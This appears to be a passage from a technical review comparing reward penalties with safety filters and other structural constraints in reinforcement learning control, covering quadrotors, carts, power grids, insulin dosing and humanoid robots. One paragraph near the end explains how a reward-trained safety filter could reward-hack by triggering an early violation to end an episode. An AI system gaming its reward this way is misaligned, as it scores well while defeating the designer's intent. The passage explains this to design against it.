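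PS2-RL did well with projection, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with the result from Krasowski and colleagues. Yun and colleagues used the derivative of the projection to train the policy, while Krasowski and colleagues did not. The barrier conditions Yun and colleagues used also restrict the vehicle before it reaches the edge.

Both replacement and projection worked best when a small fixed amount was subtracted from the reward each time the filter intervened. This raised the task reward above the average for unfiltered training and reduced the number of interventions. The benchmark doesn't compare a filter with a penalty for violations, but it shows that a penalty can be useful even when the filter already prevents every violation.

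### What a policy learns behind a filter

A policy trained behind a filter may never learn to be safe, because the filter corrects its mistakes before they have consequences. Yun and colleagues tested this by removing the projection layer from their best quadrotor controller after training. The quadrotor then exceeded its altitude limit in all 1,000 test episodes, peaking on average 0.49 metres above it, almost exactly level with the top of the loop it was tracking. Apparently the network had still been outputting commands to fly the unsafe loop, and the layer had kept the aircraft below the limit. Tracking also worsened without the layer, with position error rising from 0.50 to 0.84 metres.

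They also tried the reverse, adding the layer to a controller that had learned to fly the loop without any safety measures. Every episode was safe, but the errors in position, speed and orientation were 69 to 82 per cent higher than with PS2-RL, which trains with the layer in place. Both tests involved a single controller on one task, so the figures may not hold for other controllers or tasks.

Yun and colleagues didn't try adding the layer to a policy trained with a penalty. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) made a similar comparison with a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight extending slightly beyond the permitted area. Its speed and tilt were also limited. Some controllers trained without a filter and received a fixed penalty for each violation. Others trained behind a filter, with the usual penalty on the squared correction.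 The researchers tested every controller with the filter on and with it off. The highest possible return was 250.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 78.0% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 74.5% |
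| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

The correction penalty largely determined how much the policy depended on its filter to do the task. With a weight of 1, removing the filter reduced the return from 214.1 to 31.2. With a weight of 10, removing it left the average return unchanged, although the return varied more between flights. The heavier weight reduced the filtered return by less than 2 per cent. All eight kinds of controller still violated constraints when the filter was off, and raising either type of penalty made violations less frequent but did not eliminate them.

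With the filter on during the test, the best controller trained with a violation penalty came within 2 per cent of the best one trained behind the filter. This gap is small compared with the variation between flights, about 14 points. Results on a real drone were similar. With the filter on, controllers trained without any penalty scored 263.5 out of 375, those trained with a violation penalty of 1 scored 311.7, and the best of those trained behind the filter scored 316.1. A policy that has learned to stay away from the limits can therefore work well with a filter that was not used in its training. The large loss that Yun and colleagues measured when they added their layer after training may have occurred partly because their controller had learned nothing about the ceiling.

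Training behind the filter made a bigger difference to the training process, where violations fell from at least two-thirds of all steps to about one in 450. A few remained because the researchers let the filter relax its limits slightly when it couldn't find a solution. The filtered controllers also reached a return of 200 in far fewer training steps, though each step took about five times as long to compute. However, the filtered runs, unlike the unfiltered ones, always began in states that the filter had certified as safe. This is one of the unequal conditions that Hamilton and colleagues criticise, and it accounts for part of the advantage in training. The final simulated tests used the same 100 starting states for every controller.

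Hamilton and colleagues studied dependence on a larger scale. They trained 880 controllers, with ten runs for each setting, and tested each one with and without its filter. The settings covered four types of filter, two training algorithms and several ways of telling the policy about corrections, including penalties. They conclude that training with a filter always carries a risk of dependence. The best filters for learning used a predefined safe set and switched to a fallback controller at its edge, which is a form of replacement. This agrees with what Krasowski and colleagues found. Hamilton and colleagues also stress that training with a filter still requires a well-defined reward.

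CBF-RL, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses both a barrier-function filter and extra reward terms during training. One term reduces the reward in proportion to how far a proposed action violates the barrier condition. Another adds a bonus that is largest when the filter leaves the action unchanged. These terms are meant to teach the policy to propose safe actions itself rather than rely on the filter. Yun and colleagues kept the filter on during testing in the version they built for their comparison, so their results don't show whether the policy could have stayed safe without it. The version's poor tracking isn't strong evidence against combining the filter with reward terms, since Yun and colleagues attribute it to the barrier functions.

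*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a test in which the researchers removed a filter and its penalty together. Their controllers had to stabilise a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a quadrotor while updating their commands as rarely as possible. Without the filter and the penalty, the average time between updates fell from 0.39 to 0.27 seconds for the pendulum, from 0.31 to 0.17 for the cart and from 0.28 to 0.22 for the quadrotor. The cart and the quadrotor also became considerably less stable. The controllers benefited from the combination, but the test can't separate the filter's effect from the penalty's.

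## Whether structural constraints hold up better when conditions change

Almost all the comparisons so far tested controllers in the same simulated conditions they had learned in. In use, a controller may face weaker brakes, an unfamiliar obstacle course or a new patient. After changes like these, controllers with a filter have usually done better than controllers without one. But in many of the tests the filter also had information about the new conditions that the policy lacked, and researchers have rarely tested controllers trained with a well-tuned penalty under the same changes.

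### What the policy and the filter each rely on

Reward penalties and structural constraints can both fail when conditions change. A penalty shapes the policy's behavior only in states like those it encountered in training. A safety filter, which is one kind of structural constraint, checks every action but relies on a model of the system that may be out of date.

Which weakness matters more depends on what has changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes changes in the starting state, the dynamics, the reward and the observations. Suppose the cart always started at rest at position 0 during training, but now starts at −0.9 with a speed of 1.5. The policy was not trained on that state, but the filter's formula still applies. The cart needs 1.125 units to stop and has 1.9 available.

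The formula is wrong if grease halves the braking power, and a faulty speedometer can cause similar errors. If it reads 10 per cent low, a cart at position 0.5 moving at 1.05 appears to be moving at 0.945. The filter calculates a stopping distance of 0.45 and accepts the state, although the cart needs 0.55 units and has only 0.5.

We should therefore expect a filter to help most with changes in things it measures, such as an obstacle's position, and least with changes in things its model assumes, such as tyre grip.

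### A lost power line and an unfamiliar grid

Malik trained controllers on a small simulated power grid, then tested them under two changed conditions. In one, a transmission line was out of service, so the other lines had to carry its power. In the other, the controllers ran a larger grid without retraining. A run ended when the grid collapsed or after 200 steps. The peak load in the table is the highest load on any line during a run, as a share of that line's limit, so anything above 1 is an overload.

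| Test | Controller | Steps survived (of 200) | Average peak load | Filter interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line outage | Plain policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Line outage | Policy with filter | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Line outage | Hierarchical policy with filter | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Larger grid | Plain policy | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Larger grid | Filter only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Larger grid | Hierarchical policy, no filter | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
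| Larger grid | Hierarchical policy with filter | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The outage test is the best evidence for Malik's claim. On the small grid without an outage, the plain policy lasted 164 steps on average and the filtered policy 188. The filter added about 23 steps in normal conditions and 108 after an outage, which fits the idea that structural protection matters more as conditions move further from those in training.

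But the filter didn't keep the grid within its limits. The average peak load in the filtered runs was 1.14, so at least some of them had overloads. These overloads seem to have been avoidable, because Malik tested all the controllers under identical conditions and the hierarchical one kept its average peak at 0.85. The cause may be the weakness of one-step checks described earlier. The paper's appendix also says that the filter replaces a blocked action with doing nothing, and doing nothing may be unsafe too.

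The filter can't explain most of the hierarchical controller's success either. It intervened an average of 0.25 times per run over 20 runs, or five times in total, so in at least 15 runs the hierarchical policy lasted all 200 steps without its help. A hierarchy is a kind of architecture, so this still supports "architectural design" in a broad sense. But a hierarchy isn't a structural constraint, because the high-level policy learned its choices from the reward, and the hierarchy itself doesn't rule out dangerous ones. Malik did not report an outage test of the hierarchy without the filter, which would have shown how much the filter added.

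All four controllers lasted the full 200 steps on the larger grid, so the test was too easy to distinguish them. The plain policy's peak load was only 0.01 higher than the full system's, and because Malik doesn't report variation between runs, a difference that small may be chance. The filter-only result is hard to interpret because Malik describes this controller in one place as the plain policy with a filter and in another as a filter correcting random actions. According to the appendix, the only available actions were doing nothing and disconnecting a single line. A controller that always did nothing might also have lasted 200 steps, so it would have been a useful comparison.

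The policies had not been trained on the larger grid, but the filter used a simulation of that grid to check each action. Malik also didn't test a heavier overload penalty or training with outages, either of which might have been enough for the plain policy to succeed.

### Insulin doses for unseen patients

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tests controllers that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. The aim is to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and low glucose is a more urgent danger than high glucose. The main measure is time in range, the share of time a patient's glucose stays within those limits.

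The researchers used eight algorithms to train controllers under a cost limit. They covered type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump and type 2 without one, each in children, adolescents and adults. For every combination, a controller learned on one virtual patient in one-day episodes. It then treated nine other patients with different insulin sensitivities and absorption rates for seven days each.

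Seven of the eight algorithms produced controllers that kept their training patients in range 83 to 89 per cent of the time and new patients in range 74 to 78 per cent of the time. The eighth algorithm's controller kept even its training patient in range only 37 per cent of the time. Some of the new patients may simply be harder to treat, and the study doesn't show how well a controller trained on them would have done. Still, a drop of 8 to 13 percentage points across such different algorithms is good evidence that meeting a cost limit in training doesn't ensure safety elsewhere.

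Kwon and colleagues then added a filter to the finished policies. At each step, the filter combines the insulin doses the policy rates highest with every possible meal size and predicts the patient's glucose over the next two hours. If a combination would take glucose too low or too high, the filter makes that combination less likely. The gains the study highlights are for type 2 patients with a pump, whose time in range rose by 14 percentage points with a Lagrangian method, to 93 per cent, and by 13.5 points with constrained policy optimisation, to 95 per cent. Averaged over all eight algorithms, the gain was 7.8 points for that group, 4.5 for type 1 patients and 4.4 for type 2 patients without a pump.

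This filter is much softer than the ones for carts and quadrotors. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the score of a risky action before the formula turns scores into probabilities. If the policy gives a dangerous dose a probability of 90 per cent and a safe one 10 per cent, subtracting 5 still leaves the dangerous dose at about 6 per cent, while subtracting 15 leaves it at about three in a million. The filter that restores safety here is therefore also a finite penalty, but it applies to the choice of action during use instead of to the reward during training.

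The filter also stops making predictions when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, a range that includes the 70 mg/dL limit. Kwon and colleagues found that small errors in this range made it overreact, for instance by recommending one emergency snack after another. The only remaining constraints on the policy in this range are the simulator's rules, which reject an insulin dose if glucose is below 70 mg/dL, if the last dose was less than an hour ago, or if the patient has already had eight doses that day. These rules apply with or without the filter, so even the "unfiltered" controllers had some structural protection.

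The study proves that an action that passes the predictive check at a threshold of 70 + ε keeps glucose above 70 mg/dL with probability at least 1 − α, if predictions over the next two hours are at most ε too high with at least that probability. The researchers set ε to 10 mg/dL. In their main accuracy test, the average prediction error was 2.8 mg/dL. But in a separate test of how the predictor adapts to patients, average errors ranged from about 8 mg/dL in adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 mg/dL in children with type 1. A margin of 10 mg/dL would often be too small for those children.

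### New obstacle courses

In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach goals among round obstacles on five maps, then tested it on three new ones. The first had more obstacles and swapped the start and goal areas, the second had narrower passages, and the third had obstacles of different sizes and shapes with even tighter gaps. The table shows how often each controller reached the goal.

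| Controller | Slight change | Medium change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 34% | 21% | 17% |
| Barrier filter that checks only present clearance | 59% | 43% | 18% |
| Backup filter, quadratic program | 99% | 75% | 67% |
| Backup filter, single formula (SAFTER) | 99% | 89% | 61% |
| SAFTER, approximate training gradient | 90% | 42% | 6% |
| SAFTER, no penalty for corrections | 96% | 94% | 76% |

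The backup filters gave by far the best protection because their safety test works as well on a new map as on an old one. They use a laser scan to locate the obstacles, then test whether the robot could still stop without hitting one. A new map changes where the obstacles are but not how the robot stops. On two real obstacle courses, with 30 trials on each, the robot reached the goal in 73 and 77 per cent of trials with the SAFTER filter, compared with 10 and 0 per cent without a filter.

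The simpler barrier filter, however, did no better than no filter on the hardest map. It keeps the robot from approaching obstacles too fast, but doesn't test whether the robot has room to stop.

For the row with the approximate gradient, Cinun and Hu kept the filter the same, both in training and afterwards. They changed only the calculation that updates the policy, so that it treated the filter as if it left every action unchanged. Success on the hardest map fell from 61 to 6 per cent, and in the other 94 per cent of episodes the robot hit something or fell over. The filter's guarantee applies to a simplified model of the robot that responds smoothly to commands, and it requires that some action always passes the check. The walking robot didn't always meet those conditions, and a poorly trained policy led it into dangerous situations far more often. This counts against Malik's description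 of a filter's protection as independent of the quality of the policy.

The last row concerns the usual penalty for actions that the filter has to correct. The robot did slightly better with the penalty on the map most like the training maps, but it did better without the penalty on the other two, perhaps because it had not learned to avoid corrections in ways that suited only the five training maps. The study did not test a range of collision penalties, so it compares filters with one another and with an ordinary policy, but not with a policy trained on a well-tuned reward.

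### Filters with the wrong model

Unlike new obstacles, slippery ground makes the filter's model incorrect. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) tests this in simulation by reducing the friction without updating the models that the planner and the filter use. The tests covered 16 obstacle layouts at 4 metres per second. With friction at 85 per cent of the assumed value, the planner alone was unsafe on three layouts and the filtered system on none. At 70 per cent, the planner alone was unsafe on seven layouts and reached the goal on six, while the filtered system was unsafe on one and reached the goal on 11.

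So a filter can still help when its model is moderately wrong. But 16 layouts is a small sample, and the comparison is with a planner rather than a learned policy. The planner chose its path by simulating many possibilities with a model that also assumed full friction.

That filter used slack, which lets it violate its condition slightly, incurring a penalty, when no action satisfies the condition. It needed slack in 0.16 per cent of steps at normal friction and in about 1 per cent or slightly more on the slippery ground. As Kushwaha and Biron point out in their review, slack turns a strict limit back into a penalty that someone has to tune and monitor.

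Kushwaha and Biron (2026) also tested a filter whose model was poor from the start. In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, they built the filter around a model learned from 10,000 steps of random actions and compared it with a fixed penalty and a Lagrangian method. The table gives the share of unsafe steps after training.

| Task | No protection | Penalty | Lagrangian | Filter |
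|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 23.0% | 21.8% | 20.4% | 0% |
| Moving the cart along a set path | 35.0% | 18.3% | 33.2% | 0% |
| Flying a quadrotor along a set path | 12.5% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Two-legged walking under a speed limit | 77.8% | 13.1% | 3.3% | 37.0% |
| Running under a speed limit | 97.9% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 82.8% |

On the cart, where the model was very accurate, the filter prevented every violation without reducing the reward. On the walking robot, whose feet keep striking the ground, the model was inaccurate and both reward-based methods were safer than the filter. The penalty weight was 1 on every task, so a better-tuned penalty might have done well on the cart too. Each figure comes from only three training runs, and the filter's results on the walking robot varied a lot between them.

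The environment stayed the same in these tests, but the filter still faced a distribution shift. Its model was learned from random actions, while a trained policy moves the robot through quite different states. Kushwaha and Biron acknowledge that their probability guarantee generally fails for this reason while the policy is learning. They also found that an engineer can measure the model's error before training and use it to predict whether the filter will work. This is a practical advantage over a penalty, whose effect becomes clear only after training.

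Some model errors matter less than others. *V-OCBF* (2025) added random noise of up to 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the control range to the filtered actions of a simulated ground vehicle, and safety fell only slightly. But random noise pushes in both directions and partly cancels out over time, while the error from weak brakes is always in the same direction.

### Margins and models that adapt

Engineers can add a safety margin to the barrier condition to allow for model error. In the form that *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) gives, with η again as the share of the safety margin h that the system may use up in one step, it reads

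h(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − η) h(now)

The true system satisfies the original condition if the model never overestimates the next value of h by more than c and if, at every step, at least one action passes the stricter test.

That proviso is easy to overlook. Suppose the cart's filter assumes full braking power but the true power is 0.9. At a speed of 0.9, the model's error is slightly less than 0.01 per step, so a margin c of 0.01 seems sufficient. If the cart is at position 0.585 at that speed, where h is exactly 0.01, and η is 1, the filter accepts full braking because the model predicts that h will stay at 0.01. But h falls to about 0.001. At the next step no action passes the test, and even with the brakes fully on, the cart hits the wall at a speed of about 0.25, because it needed 0.45 units of track to stop and had only 0.415. The margin covered the error in one step but not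 the errors that accumulated over the whole stop. A filter designed for a braking power of 0.9 from the start would have avoided the crash.

A fixed margin also makes the system cautious even when nothing has changed. *LBA-CBF* (2026) proposes a filter that adapts to sudden changes in load, wind or road grip. The filter keeps a set of candidate models and, at every step, compares their recent predictions with what happened. It uses only the last few observations, so data from before the change soon stop affecting the comparison.

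For the cart, the candidates could be normal brakes and greasy brakes with half the power. From a speed of 0.95, one step of full braking should reduce the speed to 0.85 with normal brakes and to 0.90 with greasy ones, so one step is enough to tell them apart. But if the grease affects only braking, the filter gets no evidence until the cart brakes. If the cart first brakes at position 0.5, it is already in an infeasible state by the time the filter has identified the grease, because it needs about 0.8 units to stop and has about 0.4.

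### Training on many versions of the system

A designer can also prepare the policy for change through domain randomisation, in which the simulator varies the system's physical properties between training episodes so that the policy has to work across a range of them. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) says that policies trained this way have a good record of transferring from simulators to real machines. It also notes that the known mathematical bounds on the gap between simulator and machine require a finite set of actions, which most robots don't have.

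Suppose each training episode gives the cart a braking power between 0.5 and 1, chosen at random, and the policy has no way to measure it. A cart that passes position 0.5 at speed 0.75 will crash in one episode out of eight. With a large enough penalty, the best policy keeps its speed there to about 0.71, which is safe even with the worst brakes. This policy can handle the grease without a filter. It gives the same protection as a filter that assumes half power, and the cart drives just as slowly on good brakes.

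The designer still has to guess the right range. If it includes carts with no brakes, some episodes have no safe solution once the cart is moving, and a heavily penalised policy may learn to stay where it is. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) warns that very broad variation can lower performance by adding unsolvable scenarios. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared policies trained without variation and with four increasingly wide ranges, measuring reward but not safety. Wider ranges covered more conditions but made learning harder, and the best width depended on the task and the algorithm.

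Training on varied simulators can fail even if every simulator is very close to the real system. *SPiDR* (2025) gives an example with a cost limit in which a policy trained on any mixture of the simulators chooses the higher-reward action, which breaks the limit in the real system. Small errors in cost add up, so with γ at 0.99, a simulator that understates the cost by 0.002 per step understates the discounted total by about 0.2. That is enough to hide a violation if the policy is already close to its limit.

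The entropy bonus described earlier is another way to harden a policy, although its tests covered only disturbed actions.

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly comparing a hardened policy with a filter. A simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, in 1,000 random layouts. Some controllers learned from safety terms in the reward, some from a barrier filter, and some from both. The researchers then repeated the training with random disturbances to the robot's velocity, typically about 20 per cent of its top speed.

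With safety terms in the reward and no filter, the robot succeeded in 91.9 per cent of layouts without disturbances and 87.6 per cent with them. With both the reward terms and the filter, it succeeded in 99.0 per cent either way. When the researchers switched off the filter after this combined training, it succeeded in 92.7 per cent without disturbances and 91.7 per cent with them. A controller trained with the filter but no safety terms in the reward succeeded in 98.8 per cent of layouts without disturbances when the filter was on, and 38.7 per cent when it was off.

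The filter therefore helped both during training and in use. But the disturbances were also present in training, so the experiment did not test how the controllers handled an unexpected change. Yang and colleagues also tried only one set of reward weights. They then trained a humanoid robot with the filter, the reward terms and varied simulations, but ran it without the filter, because noisy estimates of the robot's position and speed make a filter hard to run on real hardware. The robot walked around obstacles and climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, where a robot without the safety training stumbled.

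### Structure or better information

A filter might cope better with change because it checks every action, or because it contains knowledge that the policy never received. The diabetes study helps to separate these explanations because Kwon and colleagues tested both the predictive filter and one with fixed rules, modelled on the safety features of commercial insulin pumps. The fixed-rule filter forces a snack and blocks insulin when glucose is below 70 mg/dL. It also blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling, and forces a dose when glucose is above 250 and little insulin is still active.

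The rule-based filter is the stricter structural constraint because most of its rules block actions outright. With type 1 patients and the Lagrangian method, it cut the rate of low-glucose events from 13.3 to 3.5 per cent, slightly better than the predictive filter's 4.0. But the rate of high-glucose events rose from 2.0 to 14.2 per cent, compared with 2.4 for the predictive filter. Time in range fell from 79 to 73 per cent with the rule-based filter and rose to 86 with the predictive one. Both filters checked the same policy's actions on the same patients. The main difference was that only the predictive filter could predict the effect of a dose, so much of the benefit came from the prediction.

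The predictor also had broader training data than the policies, each of which learned from one patient. Kwon and colleagues describe the predictor's training data by age group, and they separated training from test data by day, not by patient, so the predictor may have learned from the same virtual patients on whom they tested the filter. The predictor also adjusts to each patient by reweighting its internal models to fit that patient's recent glucose readings. This adjustment reduced its errors by only 1 to 10 per cent, which suggests that most of its advantage came from the shared model. The researchers restricted each policy to one patient because real data are scarce, but a policy trained on many virtual patients would have been a fairer comparison.

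The obstacle courses are better evidence for structure itself, because there the policy received the same laser scan as the filter. The filter added a rule, written by engineers, for turning that scan into a safe action, and the rule held on every map. The policy had to learn a similar rule from five maps, and on its own it mostly failed.

The power-grid results can't show whether structural constraints hold up better when conditions change, because the filter had a simulator of the new grid. A further test could run the filter on the new grid with an outdated model, such as one that still includes a line that has gone out of service. Another could train the plain policy in the filter's simulator. If the filter still performed better in both tests, its advantage would come from checking each action; otherwise, it would come from having information about the new grid. Even then, structural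 constraints would have the practical benefit noted earlier, that an engineer can correct a filter's model without retraining the policy.

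## Where reward shaping is still needed

Even a filter with an accurate, up-to-date model only rules actions out. It can't choose between two unavoidable crashes, make a robot walk smoothly, or guide training towards a manoeuvre that random exploration never finds. Designers use rewards and penalties for these problems, and often to train the filter itself.

### When every option does harm

The cart at position 0.5 and speed 1.2 can't stop before the wall, so a filter that accepts only safe actions rejects every action. FAITH, the system that Zhang and colleagues tested on a version of this cart, ranks the outcomes with a harm function, which gives each state a number that is positive if the state is unsafe and larger for worse violations. In their version the cart can overrun the limit at position 1, and the harm is the distance past it. Full braking stops the cart at 1.22, so the harm peaks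 at 0.22. Braking at half power stops it at 1.94, with a peak harm of 0.94.

The aim is to maximise return while keeping peak harm at or below zero wherever that is possible, and to minimise peak harm everywhere else. One network learns Q(s, a), the lowest peak harm the system can still achieve after taking action a in state s. A second network, the filter, turns the policy's proposal into the action that the system carries out. Training adjusts the filter to minimise

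(a − a_policy)² + λ max(0, Q(s, a) + δ)

where δ is a small safety margin and λ is a weight. If the proposal is safe by at least the margin, the second term is zero and the filter should leave the proposal alone. If no action is safe, the second term is positive for every action, and a large λ pushes the filter towards the least harmful one. Zhang and colleagues prove that an exact solution exceeds the lowest predicted harm by at most D²/λ, where D is the greatest distance between two actions. The cart's actions run from −1 to 1, so D is 2, and a λ of 100 keeps the excess to 0.04 or less. One formula therefore covers both situations, without a separate emergency controller.

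In the cart test, 350 of the 4,096 starting states were infeasible. From those states, FAITH's average peak harm was 0.1499, the same as for a controller that always braked optimally. An ordinary policy trained with a penalty of 100 achieved the same result. The penalty grew with the distance past the limit, so it also ranked harms by severity, and full braking is the best response by either measure. From feasible states, FAITH had no violations and earned the highest return of any method without violations.

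Zhang and colleagues then tested a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and marked some areas as occupied by people. They measured harm as the deepest that any part of the robot's body went into such an area, and did not count falling over as unsafe. In both tasks the robot started at rest and had to follow speed commands, and in one it was also pushed at the start. They compared against a barrier filter that treats the robot as a simple moving disc and adjusts its speed command. The last column covers only episodes in which every controller entered a protected area.

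| Controller | Walking: safe episodes | Walking: return | Push: safe episodes | Push: return | Push: average peak harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 | 0.253 |
| Barrier filter, α = 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 | 0.172 |
| Barrier filter, α = 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 | 0.165 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 | 0.153 |

In the walking task, FAITH kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered return. The barrier filter with α at 1 earned almost the same return and had about 12 unsafe episodes out of 4,096, compared with FAITH's 2, so FAITH's advantage is small. In the push task, FAITH's safety rate was less than one percentage point above that of the best barrier filter, a gap that could be chance. The return fell from about 116 to 80 because the robot toppled away from the protected area instead of keeping its balance. Whether that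 is a good trade depends on the harm function. The one used here counts any contact with the protected area and ignores the fall, so an owner more worried about a broken robot would need a different one.

The harm function also covers only where the body goes, not how hard it lands. Zhang and colleagues therefore added penalties for contact forces to the task reward, with larger weights for the head and hands than for the torso. In hardware trials, the robot recovered from a light push and, after a strong one, fell away from some boxes and onto its legs and torso. The penalties should encourage this behavior, but the researchers report no comparison without them, and the trials were demonstrations without statistics. The harm function also omits the force of an impact on a person, so it treats a slow lean and a fast blow of the same depth equally.

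The contact weights come from an earlier paper, *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which trained a policy that takes over a humanoid only when another network predicts an unavoidable fall. The reward multiplies the force of each contact by 1,000 for the head and hands, by 1 for the shins and shoulders, and by 0.5 for the torso, thighs and elbows. A blow to the head thus counts as much as a blow 2,000 times as strong to the torso. The weights reflect replacement cost and how much the robot needs each part.

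Meng and colleagues simulated more than 5,000 falls. When the walking controller kept running, the rate of contact with protected parts was 99 per cent and the average peak contact force was 4,036 newtons. These figures were 56 per cent and 3,138 newtons when the joints resisted movement, and 0.7 per cent and 1,279 newtons with the falling policy. On a real robot, the falling policy's peak impulse was 22 per cent lower than with resisting joints. A detector and a switch put the falling policy in charge, but only the reward specifies which falls are better.

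### Filters trained with penalties and rewards

A designer who replaces a penalty with a trained filter may still have to choose a penalty weight. In FAITH, this weight, λ, is part of the filter's training rather than the task reward, but setting it too low can be just as damaging. Zhang and colleagues raised λ gradually during training and tested four maximum values.

| Maximum λ | Cart: safe from feasible starts | Robot car: safe | Robot car: return |
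|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the standard value | 0.01% | 95.31% | 18.98 |
| Half | 99.99% | 99.48% | 18.50 |
| Standard | 100% | 100% | 19.20 |
| Double | 100% | 100% | 17.92 |

A small calculation shows how a lower weight can disable a filter. Suppose the cart is on the edge of the safe set, at position 0.875 and speed 0.5, and the policy proposes full acceleration. If the cart applies acceleration a for 0.1 units of time and then brakes fully, it overruns the limit by

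0.05 + 0.055a + 0.005a²

This is zero only at a = −1, which is full braking. Leaving out the margin, the filter minimises (a − 1)² plus λ times the overrun. The minimum is at full braking when λ is 100, but at a = 0.28 when λ is 25, so the filter then lets the cart keep accelerating. One step changes the final overrun very little, so λ has to be large, above about 89 in this state, before the filter chooses full braking over staying closer to the proposal.

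The weight that ruined the cart's filter lowered the robot car's safety by less than five percentage points, so the right weight depends on the system, as with ordinary penalties. But λ doesn't have to outweigh a task reward, so it should be easier to keep when the task changes. Zhang and colleagues tested part of this by freezing a finished filter and training a new policy behind it for the same task, and the results were similar to those of the original system.

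Other filters learn from a reward directly. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, used a reward with five parts:

- a fixed penalty for breaking a limit
- a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the proposed and the executed action
- a bonus if that difference is negligible
- a bonus for every step the system keeps running
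- a penalty if a severe violation ends the episode early

The last two terms discourage the filter from causing a violation to end the episode early. Suppose its corrections would incur a 1-point penalty at each of 100 remaining steps. Without those two terms, an immediate violation that incurs a 10-point penalty and ends the episode would score better than 100 steps of safe operation. The safety component itself would then be reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designer wanted.

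In a test of balancing a pole on a cart, with heavy noise in the proposed actions, 85.3 per cent of steps broke a limit without a filter, 9.6 per cent did with an ordinary neural network trained as the filter, and none did with the filter that Yin and colleagues propose. Their filter's network imitates the steps of a quadratic-program solver, so its structure probably contributed to the result as well as its reward.

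That form also lets engineers check the finished filter. For a linear system, they can use optimisation to search for a safe state and a proposed action from which the filter would allow an unsafe next state. If they prove that none exists, the filter will keep the system safe if it starts in a safe state. The check needs the system's equations, although training doesn't. It doesn't cover the pole on the cart, which the researchers simulated with nonlinear equations.

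*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simpler reward for its filter. The filter earns 1 for every safe step and −1/(1 − γ) on leaving the safe set, which ends the episode. With γ at 0.99 the penalty is 100, as much as the filter could earn by staying safe forever. If failure comes after N safe steps, the return is

(1 − 2γᴺ)/(1 − γ)

which is about zero for a failure 69 steps away and approaches 100 as the failure moves further into the future. An engineer can therefore read the estimated return as a measure of how long the system will stay safe.

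Training the filter with rewards and penalties brings back the approximation errors that a hand-written filter avoids. Yun and colleagues guard against these errors by simulating their reward-trained fallback before relying on it. FAITH has no such check, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks a formal guarantee.

### Preferences without a boundary

Constraints suit requirements that a system either meets or fails. Energy use is different, because using 5 per cent less is slightly better at almost any level. An engineer could set a cap, but the cap would do nothing to reduce energy use further once the robot was below it. Smoothness, comfort and style are also matters of degree.

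Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo in the Steps*, trained a humanoid to cross narrow beams, stakes and uneven boxes. Their reward has 27 terms, including these:

| Purpose | What the term measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Matching the commanded speed | 2.0 |
| Task | Not having fallen | 3.0 |
| Smoothness | Squared change between successive actions | −0.005 |
| Energy | Squared motor power, scaled for each joint | −0.00005 |
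| Posture | Squared tilt of the body | −3.0 |
| Footwork | Feet sliding while on the ground | −0.4 |
| Style | Resemblance to natural motion | 0.25 |
| Safety | Distance past a joint's position limit | −1.5 |
| Safety | Squared torque above 80 per cent of the maximum | −0.01 |
| Safety | Collisions of body parts other than the feet | −1.0 |

The terms have different units and formulas, so a larger weight doesn't necessarily mean a more important goal. The smoothness term squares each change, so moving a joint's target by 0.5 in one step is penalized five times as much as spreading the same movement evenly over five steps. For style, a separate network scores how natural the motion looks.

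No measurement determines the right weights. *STEP* (2026), another project on humanoid walking, penalises the squared change between actions with a weight of −0.1. This is 20 times as large as the other project's weight, although the two projects may scale their actions differently. *STEP* also subtracts 3 for hard foot impacts.

The joint and torque terms do have definite limits, which a filter could enforce. But the torque penalty begins at 80 per cent of the maximum, so it also discourages torques that are close to the limit but still within it. Kim, Oh and colleagues set out to use fewer reward terms and turned most of a legged robot's requirements into constraints, but they kept graded terms for low torque and smooth motion in the reward.

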